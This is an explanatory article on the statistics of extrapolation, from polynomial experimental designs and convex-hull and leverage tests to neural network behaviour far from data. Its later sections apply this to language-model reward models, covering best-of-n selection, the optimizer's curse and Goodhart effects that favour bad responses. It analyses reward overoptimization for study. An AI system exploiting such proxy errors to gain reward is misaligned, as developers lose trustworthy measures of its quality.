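We can think of p as the difference between two candidate curves. If p is small at every run, the data can hardly distinguish the candidates, and if p is large at z, they make very different predictions there. The experimenter wants runs that make the worst such ratio as small as possible. However the runs are placed, the average of p² over them can't exceed the largest value of p² in the region, so no design brings the worst ratio below the square of the maximal growth. A minimax theorem then shows that some design reaches this bound. (Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz had earlier proved a related equivalence for predictions inside the region.)

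Two lines that differ by at most one point across the sampled region can differ by at most two points at z = 2, while two quartics that agree just as closely can differ by 97. The flexibility that lets a family of curves fit more shapes inside the region also means that it contains more curves that nearly agree there and diverge outside.

Extra knowledge about the process helps only if it rules out some of those curves. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2021), in *Some explicit solutions of c-optimal design problems for polynomial regression*, studied polynomials that must equal zero at x = 0, as crop yield must when no land is planted. This constraint cuts the factor at z = 2 from 49 to 16 for a quadratic and from 9,409 to about 5,470 for a quartic, according to their formulas. It makes no difference for a line or a cubic, because the odd-numbered Chebyshev polynomials already equal zero at x =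 0, so the constraint does not rule out the most troublesome difference between two curves.

The formula for the worst ratio holds for least squares with any weighted sum of fixed features, not only polynomials. An approximate version holds for a linear reward model fitted to comparisons, where p becomes a change in the weights and the runs become the differences in features between the two responses in each pair. If the two responses in each labelled pair hardly differ along some combination of the 4,096 features, the data hardly constrain the weights along it, and a response far out in that direction could receive almost any score. Networks that also learn their features extrapolate differently, and Chebyshev's rates don't apply to them.

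How bad extrapolation looks depends on what we assume about the function. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, cite the mathematical folklore that extrapolation is "hopelessly ill-conditioned", meaning that tiny errors in the data can produce enormous errors in the result. But they show that analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near any point, can be extrapolated stably from imperfect, equally spaced samples on [−1, 1]. This works only as far as (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, where ρ measures how far into the complex plane the function remains analytic and bounded. With ρ = 2, the limit is 1.25.

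### A line fitted to a curve

The Hoel–Levine theorem assumes that the degree of the true polynomial is known, which Broniatowski and Celant call an important and strong assumption. Overestimating the degree wastes runs, and Dette and Wong (1996), in *Robust optimal extrapolation designs*, report cases where it reduces a design's efficiency by 40 to 50%. The 1:3:3 design has a similar loss. If the truth is a line and the experimenter fits a line to those runs, the variance at z = 2 is 7σ²/N, compared with 4σ²/N for the best design for a line, which is a 43% loss of efficiency.

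Guessing too low is worse, because it leaves an error that further runs don't remove. Suppose the true response is

y = α + βx + γx²

and the experimenter again puts half the runs at −1 and half at +1. The true values there are α − β + γ and α + β + γ. As the number of runs grows, the fitted line settles on the one that passes through both, which is (α + γ) + βx. Subtracting it from the truth leaves

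γ(x² − 1)

If a straight line is fitted at x = −1 and x = +1 and the true surface has a quadratic term γx², the line's error is zero at both tested points. Outside them, the size of the error is |γ|(x² − 1), which is 3|γ| at x = 2 and 24|γ| at x = 5. Repeated runs at the tested points scatter around the correct values, so they can be used to estimate the noise σ but not γ. A quadratic fitted at −1, 0 and +1 that omits a cubic term δx³ has error δ(x³ − x), which is also zero at every tested point and reaches 6δ at x = 2.

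Suppose γ is −3 points and σ is 7.5 points. At x = 2 the line then predicts 9 points too much. The standard error of that prediction is 3.75 points with 20 runs and 0.75 with 500, so the larger experiment mostly makes the experimenter more confident of a wrong answer. Runs at the centre would reveal the curvature as a 3-point gap between the average there and the average at the ends, a third of the error at x = 2. It would take about 50 runs at the centre and 50 at the ends for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

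A quadratic coefficient of about 1.5 points along the time axis would account for the 23-point error of ETH Zurich's fitted plane. NIST considers it highly unusual for an industrial process to need a third-order model, provided the experimenter has set appropriate limits for the factors. This is reassuring about curvature within those limits but is little help in predicting it beyond them.

### How much weight bias deserves

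Before 1959, most statisticians chose designs to minimize variance alone. Box and Draper pointed out that no sensible experimenter would follow the resulting advice. Spreading the runs wider reduces the variance of a fitted line, so the best design would span the process's whole operating range, including settings where nobody expects a line to fit. Box and Draper proposed assuming instead that the model is always somewhat wrong.

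In their simplest case, the experimenter wants a line that is accurate on average over the region from −1 to +1, while the truth is quadratic. The runs are symmetric about zero and c is their mean squared distance from it. The expected squared error, averaged over the region and multiplied by N/σ², is

J = [1 + 1/(3c)] + (Nγ²/σ²) · [c² − 2c/3 + 1/5]

The first bracket comes from noise and keeps falling as c grows. The second comes from bias and is smallest at c = 1/3, when the root mean square distance of the runs from the centre, √c, is 0.58. The experimenter can therefore reduce bias by pulling the runs in from the edges of the region. Moving two groups of runs from ±1 to ±0.58 cuts the bias bracket to a sixth but raises the noise bracket from 1.33 to 2.

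The best compromise depends on γ, which the experimenter doesn't know. Box and Draper reasoned that people tend to choose the region and the degree of the polynomial so that variance and bias contribute about equally to the error. The best √c is then 0.62, and it rises only to 0.72 when variance contributes four times as much as bias. Both values are close to 0.58, the best value when noise is ignored, and far from the unlimited spread that is best when bias is ignored. They concluded that if a simplification is necessary, it might be "better to ignore sampling variation rather than to ignore bias".

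They admitted that their idea of a typical experiment was imprecise. Their result concerns average error over a region of interest centred on the runs, not error at a distant point. The result was much the same with several factors, except on surfaces whose upward and downward curvatures cancel, where the bias disappears and only variance matters.

### Designs for a model that may be wrong

Box and Draper assumed they knew the degree of the true polynomial. Later statisticians allowed the true function to differ from the fitted formula by any function of limited total size, and looked for the design with the smallest worst-case error. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, gives the example of a line fitted over 40 equally spaced settings. Putting half the runs at each end gives the lowest average variance, about a third below that of spreading them evenly,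 but its worst-case squared bias is 20 times as large. Wiens proves that a single family of designs, with one tuning constant, contains the best design for any limit on the bias and the best for any limit on the variance. Hu and Wiens (2026), in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, found that the same designs, with a minor change in that constant, remain optimal in large samples for fitting methods that resist outliers.

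Wiens and Xu applied this approach to prediction at a single point outside the data. The errors for the three designs below are in units of σ²/N and assume that the possible departure from the formula is equal in size to the noise. The worst cases allow for a wrong formula and for noise that varies from setting to setting.

| Design | Line at 1.5, formula correct | Line at 1.5, worst case | Quadratic at 5, formula correct | Quadratic at 5, worst case |
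|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel–Levine | 2.25 | unlimited | 2,401 | unlimited |
| Bias-robust | 4.71 | 9.27 | 3,950 | 6,406 |
| Evenly spread | 7.75 | 12.12 | 6,921 | 10,341 |

The Hoel–Levine design is better than "unlimited" suggests, because the possible departures include arbitrarily tall, narrow spikes exactly at the tested points, and every design with a finite number of settings fails against those. Wiens and Xu also compared practical ten-run versions, limiting the size of the departure at the tested points themselves. For a straight line extrapolated to 1.5, the robust design then had about half the Hoel–Levine design's worst-case bias from the fit and 1.6 times its variance. That seems a reasonable trade-off unless the experimenter has good reason to trust the line.

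Wiens and Xu also have to assume a limit on how far the true response departs from the formula at the outside point itself. No arrangement of runs inside the region can reduce that part of the error. If the true response is a parabola, a line fitted to evenly spread runs has a slightly larger error at x = 2 than a line fitted to runs at the two ends (3.67|γ| compared with 3|γ|). But the spread-out runs can reveal the bend, so that the experimenter stops using a line.

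The limit therefore has to come from knowledge of the process. Huang, in *Design Problems in Model Robust Regression and Exact D-Optimality*, assumes a bound on a higher derivative of the true curve. If the second derivative is at most M in size across the data and out to the point z, a line through the true values at ±1 is wrong by at most M(z² − 1)/2 at z. Draper and Guttman, in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, treat the omitted terms as random. If γ has mean zero and standard deviation τ, the line fitted at ±1 has an expected squared error of 5σ²/N + 9τ² at x = 2. More runs shrink only the first term, and a margin of error based on a guessed τ is also a guess.

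These methods have had little influence on everyday practice. Fifty years after Box and Draper's paper, *Perspectives on Prediction Variance and Bias* (Piepel, 2010) found that few software packages included methods that account for bias and that experimenters didn't routinely use them. The help page for *Prediction Variance Profile* (2026), a plot in the widely used statistics program JMP, still recommends the design with the lower average prediction variance. By that measure, a design with all its runs at the two ends scores better than one that keeps some runs in the middle to check for a bend.

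## How can anyone tell that a point lies outside the data?

The simplest test is to check whether each variable is within its range in the data. But a point can pass that test on every variable and still be a combination the data doesn't cover. Statisticians call prediction at such a point hidden extrapolation. Stricter tests check the variables together, and different tests can give different results for the same point.

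### Ten wooden beams

*Leverage*, a set of lecture notes from Dalhousie University, uses data on the strength of ten wooden beams. Their specific gravity runs from 0.406 to 0.604 and their moisture content from 8.8 to 11.1, and the denser beams tend to be drier. A beam with a specific gravity of 0.60 and a moisture content of 11.0 falls within both ranges, but none of the ten is both that dense and that damp. The plane fitted to the data predicts a strength of 12.5 for such a beam. The measured strengths run from 11.0 to 13.1, so no one could tell from the predicted strength alone that the beam lies outside the data.

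The convex hull of the data is the smallest convex region that contains every data point. In two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. A point x lies inside if it is a weighted average of the data points,

x = Σ α_i x_i, with every α_i ≥ 0 and Σ α_i = 1

and a computer can check whether such weights exist by linear programming. The beams' hull covers about 60% of the rectangle that the two ranges define, and the dense, damp beam lies outside it.

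Leverage, which sets the variance of a prediction, is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance D from the centre of the data:

D² = (x − x̄)'S⁻¹(x − x̄)

leverage = 1/n + D²/(n − 1)

Here n is the number of data points, x̄ is their mean and S is their covariance matrix. The second formula holds for a linear model with an intercept. Because of S⁻¹, a step from the mean against the correlation in the data raises leverage more than an equal step along it. The usual rule flags a point if its leverage exceeds the largest leverage in the data, which is 0.60 for the beams. The dense, damp beam has a leverage of 1.23, so the rule flags it.

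The table compares it with two other imaginary beams. The last column is the distance to the nearest real beam, with each variable measured in standard deviations.

| Specific gravity, moisture | In both ranges | In the hull | Leverage | Nearest beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 11.0 | yes | no | 1.23 | 1.56 |
| 0.545, 10.8 | yes | no | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.47, 9.6 | yes | yes | 0.17 | 0.87 |

The leverage limit forms an ellipse around all the data, so every point beyond it is also outside the hull. The second beam shows that a point can be outside the hull but still within the limit. Leverage also depends on the model. Adding the square of moisture to the formula, as in the lecture notes, raises the leverage of the dampest real beam from 0.42 to 0.77.

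The third beam is near the middle of the data, yet it is further from any real beam than the second one is. Neither the hull nor leverage detects gaps like this. If the data formed two separate clusters, the empty space halfway between them would have the lowest leverage. Tests of local density instead check for data near the point. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) divides the data into clusters and accepts only points inside the hull of one of them. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (2022) uses an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that split the data until points are separated. An outlier tends to end up alone after few splits, so the method rejects points that are separated this early.

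Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, imagine a medical model trained on patients aged 25 to 60, in which all the Hispanic patients were between 30 and 40. A Hispanic patient of 50 is outside the convex hull of the training data, although neither the age nor the ethnicity is new. With many variables, nobody can spot such cases by eye. Yousefzadeh and Cao propose finding the nearest point of the hull to each new patient, which shows how far the model is extrapolating and in which variables.

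### Keeping the optimizer inside

The prediction profiler in JMP, a statistics program, lets users adjust each factor with a slider and search for the settings with the best predicted result. By default, the search could go anywhere within each factor's range. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt, 2022) describes a stricter limit.

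For least-squares models, JMP calculates the leverage of each candidate setting. JMP's *Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2021) gives two possible thresholds, which by default are the largest leverage in the data and three times the average leverage. For other models, JMP uses Hotelling's T², another name for D², and sets the threshold at the mean T² of the training data plus three standard deviations. S has no inverse when there are more variables than observations, so JMP blends it with a diagonal matrix that treats the variables as uncorrelated. Users can ask for a warning or a hard limit. With the hard limit, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates so far, looks for the highest prediction among settings whose leverage or T² is below the threshold.

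In one of the paper's examples, a linear model predicts the progression of diabetes from ten variables, including age, blood pressure and several blood measurements. The model is mediocre but not useless, with an R² of 0.44 on held-out patients. The settings that maximize its prediction keep each variable within its range in the data, but they have a leverage of 8.62, while no patient in the training data exceeds 0.18. They combine high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is physically impossible because LDL is part of the total. The predicted value is also far outside the range observed in patients.

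The other example uses 6,253 production runs of steel drive shafts and a neural network that predicts surface faults and shrinkage. Again the unrestricted optimum broke the correlations between process variables, while the restricted optimum followed them. Their predicted quality was practically the same, so extrapolating gained almost nothing even by the model's own estimate. Ash and colleagues report no new measurements at any of these optima, so the examples show that an unrestricted search leaves the data, but not how bad the real results would have been.

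*On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions* (Conn, Johnson and Boveng, 2015) extended a boundary for identifying extrapolation from linear regression to other models that ecologists use. In simulated animal surveys, where the true values were known, limiting the estimates to the area inside the boundary substantially reduced their bias.

Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, ran 37,800 simulated optimizations on seven test functions with 2 to 10 variables. They fitted a model to 500 to 1,500 points, searched for its lowest value within different limits, and compared the prediction there with the function's true value. When the data were spread evenly, restricting the search to the hull cut the median error by more than a third on two functions but hardly changed it on three others. With the isolation forest,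 the change ranged from a 75% reduction to a 47% increase.

Their own method did best on six of the seven functions. It adds the measured result as an extra coordinate and takes the hull of the points in that larger space. In their illustration, the truth is (x − 1.75)², and a line fitted to four points slopes down to the left. A search confined to the ordinary hull stops at the edge, x = 1, where the line predicts 0.09 and the truth is 0.56. The extended hull rules out that prediction because it is too far below the measurement at the same place, so the search stops at about x = 1.37, where the error is less than a third as large. However, the method can never predict a result better than the best one already measured, which is a drawback when the goal is to improve on that result.

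### When every new point is outside

In high dimensions, a convex hull test classifies nearly every point as outside the data, including new points from the same source. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses points on a circle to illustrate this problem, since each point lies outside the convex hull of the others, however many there are.

A rough calculation shows why dimension matters. Suppose each of d coordinates is an independent standard normal variable. A new point then lies about √d from the centre. Along the line from the centre towards that point, the data also follow a standard normal distribution, so the furthest of N data points reaches only about √(2 ln N). If that is less than √d, a hyperplane separates the new point from all the data, and the point is outside the hull. With 100 dimensions and a million data points, the new point is about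 10 units out and the data reach about 5. For the data to reach as far as the new point, N would have to grow roughly as e^(d/2).

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread uniformly through a ball. As the dimension d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the convex hull of N existing points tends to one if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to zero if N is below it. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and a number more than 600 digits long for the 4,096 features of the linear reward model described earlier.

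The dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. Real data aren't spread through a ball, but this dimension can be high even if they vary in only a few ways, as photographs might. For example, a single curve that winds through 100 dimensions has a hull with 100 dimensions. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls prediction outside the smallest flat subspace hyperpolation. The impossible cholesterol values are nearly an example.

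Balestriero and colleagues also checked the features inside a trained image network. When they used 10 of its 512 features, chosen at random, at least 90% of test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 30 features, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for two sets of photographs. Such networks classify most test images correctly, so the researchers concluded that being outside the hull is a poor sign of whether a model will fail.

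Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the features themselves are the wrong coordinates. The paper compressed the 128 features of several small image networks with an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the original accuracy, and in those coordinates nearly all test images lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half did, which made it possible to compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image as predictors of error. Distance predicted errors better.

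The disagreement is mostly about which coordinates the word "interpolation" should apply to. Neither paper supports using the hull to predict errors in a large network, but the hull can still be useful when there are few variables. *Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science* (2023) found that, with five features, errors were low inside the hull on four datasets. Most errors outside it were also low, but some were large. The number of variables at which the hull becomes too strict depends on the data. Yousefzadeh and Cao found a considerable share of new cases outside the hull of a dataset with only 23 variables and more than a million samples.

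### What neural networks predict far from their data

Far from the data, most neural networks give less extreme outputs than polynomials do. A common building block is the ReLU unit, which outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. The output of a network of these units, plotted against its input, is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and beyond the last crease it continues in a straight line.

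Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that a network's predictions become nearly linear close to the training data. They proved that, along any direction from the origin, the slope of a two-layer network approaches a constant, and that the difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimally small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions just outside the data. Such a network can extrapolate a linear function correctly, but only if the training data surround the origin in every direction. Errors were much larger when one input was constant in training or always had the same sign.

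Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on y = x² between −3 and 3. A ReLU network that continues with the curve's slope at x = 3 predicts 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. Networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are common in language models, are flat on one side and rise on the other. Fourteen of 15 trained GELU networks kept growing in both directions because they contained units facing each way. At x = 200, one of these networks predicted 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

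Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that for images and text, predictions instead moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the best prediction that ignores the input, which is the average label for a network trained with squared error. The pattern held on eight datasets, for convolutional networks and transformers. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce internal features that matched the network's weights poorly, and the signal faded from layer to layer until the output depended mostly on the fixed bias terms.

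Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to their settings. They expect a network's output to grow without limit when the network has few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalization layers, which rescale the internal features. They expect the output to revert to a constant when there are many inputs and the features or outputs are bounded. A reward model falls between these cases because its score has no formal limit, but a language model usually normalizes its last internal state. If the length of φ is bounded, a score η·φ can't exceed that bound times the length of η. Such a reward model's score can't grow without limit, unlike the ReLU network's output on x², but the model can still give its highest scores to bad responses.

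Reversion would help optimization, because strange inputs would get average scores and the search would not favour them. Kang and colleagues used it as a safeguard. They trained a classifier to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, naming any one class earns −3.5 on average, so the system abstained more often as the images became noisier and its predictions drifted towards the averages.

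But the blurred photographs and sketches in these tests weren't chosen to get a high score. Kang and colleagues also tried adversarial images, made by changing an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. The network's predictions on these images moved away from the constant, and its internal features grew instead of fading. An optimizer also picks inputs for their effect on the output, so the inputs it picks may resemble the adversarial images more than the blurred photographs or sketches.

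### Leverage and coverage for language models

Leverage also applies to reward models, with the feature differences between paired responses as the design points. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for linear rewards in general reinforcement learning, not for language models in particular. If z_k is the feature difference in the k-th labelled pair, the design matrix is

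V = λI + Σ z_k z_k'

where λI is a small multiple of the identity matrix that ensures V has an inverse. The leverage of a new pair with difference z is z'V⁻¹z, and the uncertainty about which response is better grows with its square root. For a language model, one can take the features from the reward model's last layer.

Suppose there are two features, and the responses in each of 100 labelled pairs differ by 1 on the first and by only 0.1 on the second, with the four combinations of signs equally common. With λ = 1, V has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new pair that differs by 1 on only the first feature has a leverage of about 0.01. A pair that differs by 1 on only the second has a leverage of 0.5, and its uncertainty is about seven times as large. A pair can have this higher leverage even if each response looks ordinary on its own.

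Coverage coefficients compare probabilities instead of features. If μ is the policy that produced the labelled responses and π is the optimized policy, the strictest version is

C = the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses

If C is 7, no response is more than seven times as likely under π as it was in the data. Best-of-n sampling from μ can't raise C above n, because each of the n draws has only the original chance of producing a given response. If π can produce a response that μ never does, C is infinite.

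A softer version averages the ratio over the responses that π produces. This average is one plus the chi-squared divergence, which, like the KL divergence, can serve as a penalty. In the earlier example of a dull answer and an odd one, suppose the labelled answers came from the reference policy, which gives the odd answer 1% of the time. With β = 0.5, C is about 7 but the average ratio is only 1.4. With β = 0.1, both are about 100. If a developer in this second case reweights 10,000 scored answers to estimate how good the new policy is, those answers are worth roughly as much as 100 from the new policy itself, because only about 100 of them are odd.

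For long responses, these ratios have a problem much like the hull's. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. If π makes each token of a 500-token response just 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is about 145. By this measure, even a harmless change of style can seem far from the data.

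A version based on features is more forgiving. For a linear reward model, it is the largest value, over all weight vectors w, of

(average of (w·z)² over the new policy's pairs) / (average of (w·z)² over the labelled pairs)

where the new policy's pairs set its responses against reference responses. A response that μ would almost never produce can still be well covered if its features differ from the reference response's in ways that the labels tested. This version also works when the labelled responses came from people or from models whose probabilities the developer can't obtain. But it relies on the features to register what is unusual about a response. If the network gives a strange response nearly the same features as a familiar one, both its leverage and this coefficient will be low, and neither will warn the developer.

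## Why does searching for the highest prediction make the error worse?

At a point picked at random, a prediction is about as likely to be too low as too high. A search for the highest prediction favours points where the prediction is too high, so the chosen point looks better than it is, even when every point has been measured equally well. The search also tends to leave the sampled region for places where the fitted formula has the wrong shape and the true result can get worse as the prediction rises.

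### The best-looking option

NIST's five repeated runs had an average yield of 41.5%, and the best reached 48.29%. Someone who mistook them for runs at five different settings and chose the best setting would expect about 48% next time but would probably get closer to 41.5%. On average, the highest of five results from equally good settings is 1.16 standard deviations above their true mean, or 8.7 percentage points for this process.

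Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let v_i be the true value of option i and V_i its estimate. Let c be the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, and b the option that is truly best. Then

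V_c − v_c ≥ V_c − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b

because no true value exceeds v_b and no estimate exceeds V_c. The noise has no influence on which option is truly best, so V_b − v_b averages zero. The average of V_c − v_c, the disappointment, therefore can't be negative. It is zero only if the best option always gets the highest estimate. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

With independent normal errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and 1.54 for ten. Real differences between the options reduce it. If three options are truly worth −1, 0 and 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best one is chosen 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, a mistake that Smith and Winkler (2007) traced to their simulation and corrected.) Errors that all the options share do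 less harm. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same estimate of the oil in the ground, an error in that estimate shifts all the plans together and has less effect on which one is chosen.

### Keeping the best of n responses

Best-of-n sampling is this kind of choice. Suppose a response's true quality and the reward model's error are independent standard normal variables, and the proxy score is their sum. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the average highest value among n standard normal draws, which is 1.766 for n = 16. The best of 16 responses therefore has an average score of 1.766 × √2 = 2.50. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each accounts for half of that score on average, or 1.25.

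| n | Average proxy score | Average true quality | KL divergence (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 |

The shortfall grows with n, but so does the true quality. More generally, if quality X and error Z are independent and normal with mean zero, a response with score s has an expected quality of

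s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) notes that animal and plant breeders use the same relation to predict how much of a selected trait the next generation will inherit. If the error variance is four times the quality variance, the best of 1,000 responses scores 7.25 and has a true quality of 1.45. Noisier scores shrink the gains, but the fraction of the score that reflects true quality is always positive and the highest score keeps rising as more responses are sampled, so the average quality of the selected response never falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this result to interpret experiments in which the gold reward eventually fell. Either the errors had a different distribution from the one the result assumes, or something besides noise was involved.

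The last column of the table is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the best-of-n policy's probability to the reference policy's. The average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n responses is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n.

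Many papers give this formula as the exact KL divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes the n draws are all different. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for most long responses but not for one-word answers.

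Beirami and colleagues also show that the reward model scores a best-of-n response above a fresh draw from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16. In the normal example, the chosen response is truly better than the fresh draw only about 83% of the time.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

The guarantee that quality never falls assumes that the errors are equally large for every response. Suppose that you know one option is worth exactly 1, and you compare it with 100 worthless options, each estimated with an error of standard deviation 1. The highest of those 100 estimates averages 2.5, so you will almost always choose a worthless option. With only one worthless option in the comparison, you would make that mistake about 16% of the time. (Rare but enormous errors can also make further selection useless or harmful, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024),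 in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove.)

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a system that proposes changes to itself and keeps those that appear to help. If a change makes the system worse by an amount e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e, the change will still look like an improvement 16% of the time, and the measured gain in those cases will average about 0.5e.

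The standard error of a fitted surface's prediction grows with distance from the data. Suppose that neither temperature nor time had any effect on NIST's yield. Each fitted slope would still have a standard error of about 3.4, so the plane would rise by an average of 4.3 points per coded unit in its steepest direction. Five units out in that direction, it would predict an average gain of about 21 points, all of it from noise. More factors make this worse because the search can combine the errors in all the slopes. The steepest slope produced by noise averages 1.25 standard errors with two factors, and would average 64 with 4,096 factors estimated equally well.

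Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the decision-maker combines each estimate with a prior expectation before comparing the options, giving noisier estimates less weight. If each adjusted estimate is the correct average of the true value given all the estimates, this also holds for the option with the highest adjusted estimate, so the average disappointment is zero. In the best-of-n example, this means halving every score, which corrects the expectation but leaves the choice unchanged. When the errors differ in size, the adjustment can change the choice as well. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. Repeated measurements can help estimate them by showing how large the noise is.

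### A curve that turns down

If a process's true response is x − x²/4, exact measurements at x = −1 and x = +1 give −1.25 and 0.75, and the line fitted to them is x − 1/4. Between the two points, the line's error is at most 1/4, and the line correctly shows that the response increases with x.

Beyond x = 1, the line keeps rising at the same rate while the true curve flattens. The curve peaks at x = 2, where the line predicts 1.75 and the true value is 1. At x = 4, the line predicts 3.75 and the true value has fallen back to zero. The error is (x² − 1)/4, from the formula derived earlier for a line fitted to a quadratic. The measurements have no noise, so none of this error comes from selecting predictions that are too high by chance.

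Best-of-n sampling can produce the same rise and fall. Suppose that responses differ only in one feature x, which has a standard normal distribution under the reference policy, and that their true quality is x − x²/4. The best straight-line fit to this whole population is again x − 1/4, and it accounts for 89% of the variation in quality. A developer who used this line as a reward model would get:

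| n | Average predicted quality | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.52 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.99 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 3.60 | 0.12 |

True quality peaks at about 0.94, when n is around 35. Up to that point, the line is a useful guide despite its errors. A developer who looked only at predicted quality would see no change at the peak.

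New data of the same kind would reveal the error in the noisy example but not in the curved one. In the noisy case, a developer could train a second reward model on fresh labels and use it to rescore the chosen responses. If its errors are independent of the first model's, the new scores will average 1.25 for n = 16, the correct value. In the curved case, a second line fitted to new measurements at −1 and +1 would be identical to the first and make the same wrong predictions.

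### Two forms of Goodhart's law

Both effects are versions of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call it regressional Goodhart when choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's noise. They call it extremal Goodhart when selection leads into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. (Their other categories cover interventions that change the relationship and people who game the measure.)

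One cause of extremal Goodhart is a model that is too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms were small in the observed region, as x²/4 is here. The other cause is a change of regime, where the process itself behaves differently beyond some boundary. For instance, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the layer of air nearest the ground. Careful measurements inside the sampled region can sometimes reveal a missing polynomial term, but even a perfect model of the lower layer would fail above it.

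Gao and colleagues describe how this could happen to a reward model. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the model may learn to reward length without limit, and optimization will then produce answers longer than anyone wants. They expected extremal Goodhart to be the main reason the gold reward fell in their experiments.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes regressional Goodhart as easier to overcome, because Bayesian methods can correct for it, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change suddenly. The curve x − x²/4 bends gently, so someone who moved in small steps and measured after each one would notice the decline soon after x = 2. If the change were sudden, the outcome might already be very bad by the first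 measurement that showed a problem.

### A small average error isn't enough

Developers usually judge a model by its average error on held-out data. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove that this error can be as small as you like while the option the model ranks highest is worthless. In their example, a treatment t can take any value from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises linearly from 0 to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly back to 0 at t = 1. The data are unlimited, noise-free and spread evenly over the whole range, and the model is a line through the origin.

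Suppose that the peak is 100 and t₀ is 0.99. The fitted line accounts for 96% of the variation in outcomes, with a typical (root mean square) error of 5.8. Its highest prediction is 99.5, at t = 1, where the true outcome is 0. Moving t₀ to 0.999 reduces the typical error to 1.8, but the highest prediction is still at t = 1, where the outcome is still 0. The data include treatments all the way to t = 1, so this is not extrapolation in the usual sense. Treatments near t = 1 are too rare to influence the fit.

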